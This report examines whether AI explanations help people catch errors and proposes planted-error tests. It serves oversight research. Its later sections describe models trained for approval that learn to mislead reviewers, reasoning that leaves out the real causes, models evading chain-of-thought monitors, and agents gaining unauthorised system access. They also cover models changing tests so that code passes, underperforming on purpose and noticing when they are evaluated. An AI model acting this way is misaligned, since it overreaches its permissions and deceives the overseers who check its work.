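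An AI system can also argue against its own answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates a language model's answers to science and maths problems from an entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too difficult for participants to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. Each format had 25 participants, who judged eight answers each.

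| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Summaries also reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and the full chain of thought produced an equally wide gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers. With only about 100 judgements of wrong answers for each format, the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. Presenting both sides is a promising idea that needs a larger trial.

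The study also shows why regulators should not rely on users' opinions of explanations. Participants rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it after the answer was produced. They also accepted more wrong answers with this format than with any other.

### A requirement to test with planted errors

The evidence for these conditions is too thin to turn any of them into a fixed design rule. A company that had to provide sources could provide useless ones, and a company that had to argue both sides could argue one of them badly. A regulator could instead require companies to show that their explanations help people catch errors, using the same method as many of these experiments:

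1. **Name the recipient and the error.** A bank might say that its explanations should help loan officers notice when the model has used a wrong account balance.
2. **Plant known errors among ordinary cases.** The advice has to be wrong given what is in the file. Fok and Weld point out that of two borrowers with identical applications, one may repay and the other default, and no loan officer could have told them apart.
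3. **Measure *a* and *b* with and without the explanation.** The company divides loan officers at random, gives both groups the same advice and shows only one group the explanations.
4. **Compare the results with a standard set in advance.** If the purpose is to catch errors, *b* has to fall, and *a* must not fall so far that the loss outweighs the benefit.
5. **Repeat the test after the model changes.** A new version may make different mistakes, and its explanations may hide them better.

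By this standard, the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment would fail because *b* rose by almost 5 points. The sources would pass, but the combination would probably fail because *b* fell by only 1.3 points.

The test would differ for other recipients. For inspectors, a regulator could plant a shortcut in a model, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags on X-rays, and check whether the inspectors find it. For applicants, a lender could send volunteers mock refusals, some based on wrong data, and count how many volunteers dispute the faulty ones.

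Current rules mostly require an explanation and specify what it must contain. None of the rules described earlier sets a minimum rate at which people must catch errors. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI comes closest, because its benchmark tests could cover automation bias.

### Cost and realism

The main practical objection to such a test is that it needs many people. Suppose loan officers follow 50% of wrong advice without explanations, and a bank hopes explanations will reduce this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the bank needs roughly 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each officer sees 10 planted errors, that means about 40 officers per group. If one file in five contains an error and each file takes ten minutes, every officer spends more than eight hours on the test. The bank would actually need more officers than this, because decisions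 by the same officer tend to be alike.

A large bank could do this occasionally, but a hospital with six radiologists could not. The developer could run one test for all its customers, which would fit the AI Act's existing requirement that providers design systems people can oversee. The developer could also reserve the full test for high-stakes systems and major updates. Recruiting lay people instead of professionals would be cheaper but could give the wrong answer, as the skin-diagnosis experiment with both groups suggests.

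Realism is harder to achieve, since planted errors can make people warier than they usually are at work. If explanations failed the test, the result would therefore be more informative than a pass, because explanations that do not help officers when they are alert are unlikely to help them when they are busy. A bank could make the test more realistic by mixing planted files into everyday work and removing them before anyone acts on them. A hospital would have to be much more careful, since a false record left in the system could harm a patient.

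Planted errors also cover only the faults that somebody has thought of. Real failures may look different, and a developer who knows which errors to expect could design explanations that expose only those. An inspector could reduce this risk by choosing the errors, drawing some from past failures, and keeping them secret until the test.

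## What this implies for oversight of advanced AI

People who oversee advanced AI systems often have no answer key, unlike a bank that plants errors in loan files and so knows which files are wrong. A system may write thousands of lines of code overnight, and the engineer who has to approve them might need a week to check them properly. The system also writes its own explanation and can argue for it well. A SHAP value can also mislead a doctor, but unlike SHAP, an advanced AI system may have been trained to win human approval.

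### When the answers are nearly always right

Better systems make fewer mistakes, which changes how a reviewer's acceptance rates affect the overall results of oversight. In an invented example, a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer without explanations accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Persuasive explanations raise these rates to 99% and 95%.

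| Out of 1,000 answers | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 49 | 10 |
| Wrong answers caught | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 935 | 971 |

With explanations, accuracy rises by almost 4 points, but the reviewer catches one error instead of four. The system alone would get 980 right, so the reviewer lowers accuracy with or without them. Her review is worthwhile only if the errors she catches are serious. Without explanations, she rejects 49 right answers to catch 4 wrong ones, so catching one error has to be worth about 12 needless rejections. That is plausible if the error would delete a hospital's records, but not if it would put a clumsy sentence in an email.

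### Arguments for wrong answers

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used GPT-3 to write arguments for both true and false verdicts. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a short explanation.

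A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less affected. Explanations were less convincing when they did not logically support the verdict, so some participants were paying attention to the content.

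Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This result is less certain because the researchers had not planned the comparison, and honest explanations may have had less room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move one point towards the truth but three points away from it. The trivia questions are also less reliable than the headlines. One published example labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

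GPT-3 argued for falsehoods because the researchers prompted it to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, can make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. In RLHF, a second model learns to predict which outputs people will approve of, and developers train the main model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly.

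The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two different rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they imitated human checking by rewarding any program that passed two simple tests. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

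| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely better at the tasks. The reviewers did not put in less effort, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

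Contradictions in a wrong explanation are one of the few clues that seem to help people reject it, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions. Training a model for approval can remove the contradictions while leaving the answer wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. The danger therefore comes from rewarding approval, and a company could create it by training a model to give explanations that users rate as clear or helpful.

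The models were small and are now old, and the reviewers had little time. A reviewer with a whole day might have found more of the errors. But the reviewers had the full passage or could run the program, while someone reviewing a month of an AI system's research may have to rely on its summary.

### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers often check this by planting a hint:

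1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours B.
3. They pick out the cases in which the model switches to B.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

If the model switches its answer in 100 cases and mentions the professor in 30, the other 70 chains of thought leave out something that probably caused the switch. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the question, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues reported that newer models that reason at length also used hints that their reasoning did not mention.

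Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not completely faithful.

A hint test can miss other kinds of unfaithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends combining it with two further tests. In one, researchers alter or remove part of the reasoning and check whether performance changes as it should if the model relied on that part. In the other, they reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, its performance depended on something in the exact wording that a reader could not see.

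Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured what explanations reveal instead of what they hide. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, a reader should expect a different answer for a younger man. The researchers measured the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects:

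gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79%, the error rate falls by 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Across 18 models, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. The tests covered 7,000 pairs of similar cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were more capable. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

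However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had accepted the principle would have predicted that it would continue again, and the inconsistency was visible only in the second case.

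The predictors were other language models, so the study does not show how much people would learn from the explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical about whether such explanations are faithful and notes that a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Mayne and colleagues recorded one answer per question, so some apparent unfaithfulness may have been random variation.

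### Reasoning read by a monitor

Almost all the experiments on operators tested explanations meant to help someone decide whether to accept an answer. A monitor instead looks for signs of misbehaviour in a system's actions, its chain of thought or both. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers typically use one advanced AI system to monitor another.

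Suppose a coding system writes in its chain of thought that it cannot fix a program, so it will change the tests to make the program pass. A monitor can flag this without judging whether the program is correct, and nobody has to find the reasoning persuasive. The chain of thought may reveal this plan even if it leaves out other things that influenced the system. But a clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Monitoring may therefore work even though explanations have had poor results for users, and its successes are not evidence that users should trust the explanations they read.

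In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) report that OpenAI's internal agents spent several days in 2026 gaining unauthorised access to computer systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught this activity, but the monitoring was not running.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works better for some kinds of misbehaviour than others. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) cites evidence that monitors reliably catch models that cheat on coding tasks, but have a mixed record with models that deliberately underperform. It also describes failures when the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, where one might expect monitoring to be safest.

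Monitors also raise false alarms, and in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) they often flagged harmless reasoning. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 5% of the harmless tasks. It will raise about 509 alarms, and fewer than 2% of them will be genuine. If people have to review the alarms, they may get used to dismissing them, much as a loan officer gets used to approving the model's recommendations.

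A language model used as a monitor can also be misled by what it reads, as fluent narratives seemed to mislead the models in Lukassen and colleagues' experiments. Davies and Bearman warn that biased reasoning can fool a monitor even when the model being monitored is not trying to deceive anyone.

### Monitoring is getting harder

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the chance to read a model's reasoning "new and fragile", and later evidence supports "fragile". In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models had little control over what their reasoning contained, and found this reassuring. Davies and Bearman report that by September, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models and had substantially more of this control. Google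 DeepMind also reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remained legible and informative.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The institute's follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

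Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an institute's estimates for maths problems. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models. In simulated tests, recent models also more often got past monitors that saw only their actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

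OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. The company studied how well models reason without writing and how far they can control what they write. Models that predict text better tend to reason better without writing, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

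An explanation requirement could speed up the decline if the chain of thought became the explanation users see, because developers would then have a reason to train the reasoning to look sound. Davies and Bearman warn that when training penalises particular content in a chain of thought, a model may learn to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour. It would be safer to give users a separate explanation and give inspectors access to the original reasoning, however untidy.

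Davies and Bearman recommend such access for qualified outsiders, along with enough information about a model's design to tell whether the model still needs written reasoning for difficult tasks. They also want developers to report how much misbehaviour a monitor catches with and without the chain of thought, which is the same comparison as giving explanations to only half of a group of loan officers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some version of this comparison, but they do so voluntarily and use different tasks and measures.

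### Making the work easier to check

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model to write solutions to school maths problems for a smaller model to check. In one role, the larger model had to write correct solutions that the smaller one would accept, and in the other, wrong solutions that would fool it. The smaller model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones.

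As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions, even though the checker in training was a machine, but worse at judging the deceptive ones. So the method can make honest work easier to check, but it can also teach a model to fool a checker. It also made answers somewhat less accurate than training only for correctness did.

Debate uses a second model to look for faults. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Proponents hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) with questions about stories the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%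 for people who had only the question.

The genuine quotations gave judges something to check, but many tasks offer nothing similar. Two copies of a model may also share a mistake that neither points out. Debate is more demanding than the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment, because each side has to answer the other. Wen and colleagues note that most research on debate and similar help for reviewers has not tested these methods on the kind of subtle, misleading errors that training produced in their own experiment.

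For mathematics and some software, a machine can check an AI system's work. The system writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program such as Lean verifies that every step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the proof is. A proof can also cover every possible input, whereas the students in Wen and colleagues' study tried a few inputs and missed bugs. But someone still has to check that the formal statement says what people meant. A program can provably follow a specification that left out a safety requirement, and nobody can write a complete specification for a fair criminal sentence or a wise medical treatment.

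Inspectors can also look inside the model instead of reading its output. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one associated with wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. On their own programming model, which had become misleading through ordinary training, the method did little better than guessing. Saliency maps also worked best on faults that an inspector already suspected.

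### What carries over from clinics, courts and lenders

The difference between accuracy and error detection also applies directly to oversight of advanced AI, as does the risk of treating agreement as confirmation. People in the used-car experiment caught fewer errors when two assessments from the same model agreed. Similarly, a monitor built from the same model as the system it watches could miss the same problems that system misses, so its approval may be weaker evidence than it seems.

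Findings about expertise carry over less well to advanced AI. Doctors resisted wrong explanations better than lay people did, and the researchers who found the asthma rule already knew that asthma was dangerous. A reviewer faced with an unfamiliar chip design or research strategy may have no such knowledge. She also can't treat strangeness as a warning sign, because a real discovery may look strange too. People who oversee work beyond their expertise may therefore do worse than the clinical experiments suggest.

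When a court jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Similarly, when a monitor blocks an AI system's action, nobody sees the consequences the action would have had. But a developer can copy the system, return it to the same situation in an isolated environment and let the action run. The developer can also change one detail and repeat the test a thousand times. No court can do this with a defendant, so overseers of AI depend less on the system's own account of what it would have done.

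Such tests are weaker for advanced systems, which may recognise them. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An ordinary credit model does not change its behaviour when audited, and Slack and colleagues had to deliberately build models that treated test cases differently from real ones. Inspectors of an advanced system have to consider that it might do this even if nobody designed it to. A system that behaves well in a test may not behave the same way in real use, though planted errors would still show whether a human reviewer notices mistakes.

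More advanced AI changes the situation least for the people its decisions affect. A loan applicant refused by an AI agent still needs to see the account balance it used. The bank can show her that figure from its own records, without relying on the agent's explanation of its reasoning, and she can check it against her statement however sophisticated the agent is.
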